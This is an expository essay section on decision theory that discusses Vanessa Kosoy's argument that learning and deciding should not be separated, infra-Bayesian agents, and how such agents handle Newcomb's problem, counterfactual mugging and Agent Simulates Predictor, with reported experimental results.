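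### Kosoy's case against separating learning from deciding

In most puzzles in this field, the agent knows from the start how the predictor behaves. In a discussion under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, called this approach confused because it assumes that we can obtain a model of the world and then study how to decide with it. Kosoy argued that a type of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning models of that type. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, she expected any reinforcement learner to take one box, because it comes to believe that doing so makes the money appear.

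This holds when the forecast matches each actual choice, but not in the version that Bell and colleagues later analysed. Kosoy noted in the same discussion that a predictor who responds to probabilities is a harder problem, because an agent can hardly learn about that behaviour from experience.

Kosoy proposed giving learners incomplete models, which describe only part of what happens. The agent values a policy by the worst average result that a model allows. This approach became known as infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy applied it to a blackmail problem like the earlier one, in which a disaster costing $1,000,000 has a 1% chance each year.

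- One model fixes the chance of disaster at 1%, whatever the agent does. An agent that refuses to pay can then count on losing no more than $10,000 a year on average.
- Another model holds that no disaster happens when the agent pays. It fits everything the agent will ever observe. But it leaves open whether a letter arrives, so in the worst case there is no letter, the agent can't pay and the disaster happens every year. That costs $1,000,000 a year.

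The model with the better guarantee determines what the agent does, so it learns to refuse.

Demski agreed that researchers shouldn't separate learning from deciding. Chris Leong replied that using a model is different from believing its assumptions. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere works whether or not space is. This is a fair defence of Slepnev's game trees, which weren't meant to describe how the player came to know the tree. The defence is weaker when the model leaves out something that changes the answer. For example, "an accurate predictor" doesn't specify whether the forecast depends on the action or the probabilities, and a value-based learner ends up making different choices in the two cases.

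Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this type. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one, where the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But they gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment didn't test learning, which is the harder half of the problem by Kosoy's standard.

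In another experiment, the agent did learn. It chose between two options that gave a reward of 1, one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse of the two kinds of world, while ordinary Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky.

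| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 0.4 |

Caution helped only in comparison with a Bayesian agent that started with a badly wrong probability, and it substantially reduced performance when most worlds were safe. No predictor was involved, so these results don't show that the agent could learn Newcomb's problem from experience.

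### Payoffs on a branch the agent never sees

Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn than Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega flips a fresh coin every round, asks for $100 on tails, and pays $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. Always paying when asked earns an average of $4,950 a round, but a boundedly rational inductive agent that chooses after hearing the request can't settle on this policy.

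1. One hypothesis recommends refusing every request and promises that the agent will lose nothing. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate on tails must rise to at least $0.
2. If the agent always pays, Omega always rewards it on heads. A hypothesis that promises $10,000 on heads keeps its promise too, so the agent's estimate there must rise to $10,000.
3. The agent actually receives $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. It therefore overestimates by $50 a round on average, which breaks the first requirement.

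If the agent instead picks a policy before each toss, it finds that paying earns more on average, so it learns to pay. Kosoy suggested the same remedy in 2019. She doubted that any agent could learn from observation that Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. But if the agent can commit in advance, it can observe how Omega responds to the commitment.

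Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and be stuck with them. Kosoy answered that the commitments should expire after a finite time. Demski suspected that choosing the time limit would raise the same difficulty as choosing how early to fix a policy in logical induction. Kosoy was also not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

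By 2021 she was more optimistic, and told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses counterfactual mugging as one of its examples and gives a sufficient condition for the theory to approximate the best decision.

The way such an agent updates helps to explain the change. Under the rule that Aryal and colleagues describe, when an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps that branch's value and adds it to later calculations as a fixed amount. After seeing tails, it therefore still values a policy of paying at $4,950 and a policy of refusing at $0.

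This gives the updateless answer, but only for an agent whose model already includes what Omega does on heads. With a fresh coin or a fresh digit of pi each time, the agent sees some rounds in which Omega pays. If Omega uses the same odd digit in every round, it always asks for money, so the agent never sees the other branch, however many rounds it plays.

### The last predictor

Demski pressed Kosoy on Agent Simulates Predictor, where repetition helps only if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy expected the agent to take one box against such a predictor, because doing so for long enough leads the predictor to fill the box in later rounds. She expected the agent to take both boxes if the predictor only analyses its code and ignores its choices. She doubted that this version was fair, and recalled a joke about a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a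 comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Nesov was inclined to agree with her about fairness.

Demski pointed out that the argument from later rounds fails for an agent that cares mostly about the present, or that is meeting its last predictor. If the agent knows which round is last, it has no reason to take one box in that round. It then has no reason to do so in the round before either, and the same reasoning can apply to many earlier rounds. Kosoy replied that an agent with little interest in the future is right to take both boxes, since by its own values the extra money now is worth more.

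Demski suggested that an agent facing a single encounter, in which the two parties have each other's source code, could use part of its thinking time to practise on smaller problems of the same kind. It might learn that in some of them it does better by deciding early, while a weak predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy sketched a version in which the predictor simulates the agent and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor can manage. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Demski's agent has to learn this from its practice problems, so it relies on those problems being similar enough to the real decision, and it has no later round in which to check whether they are.
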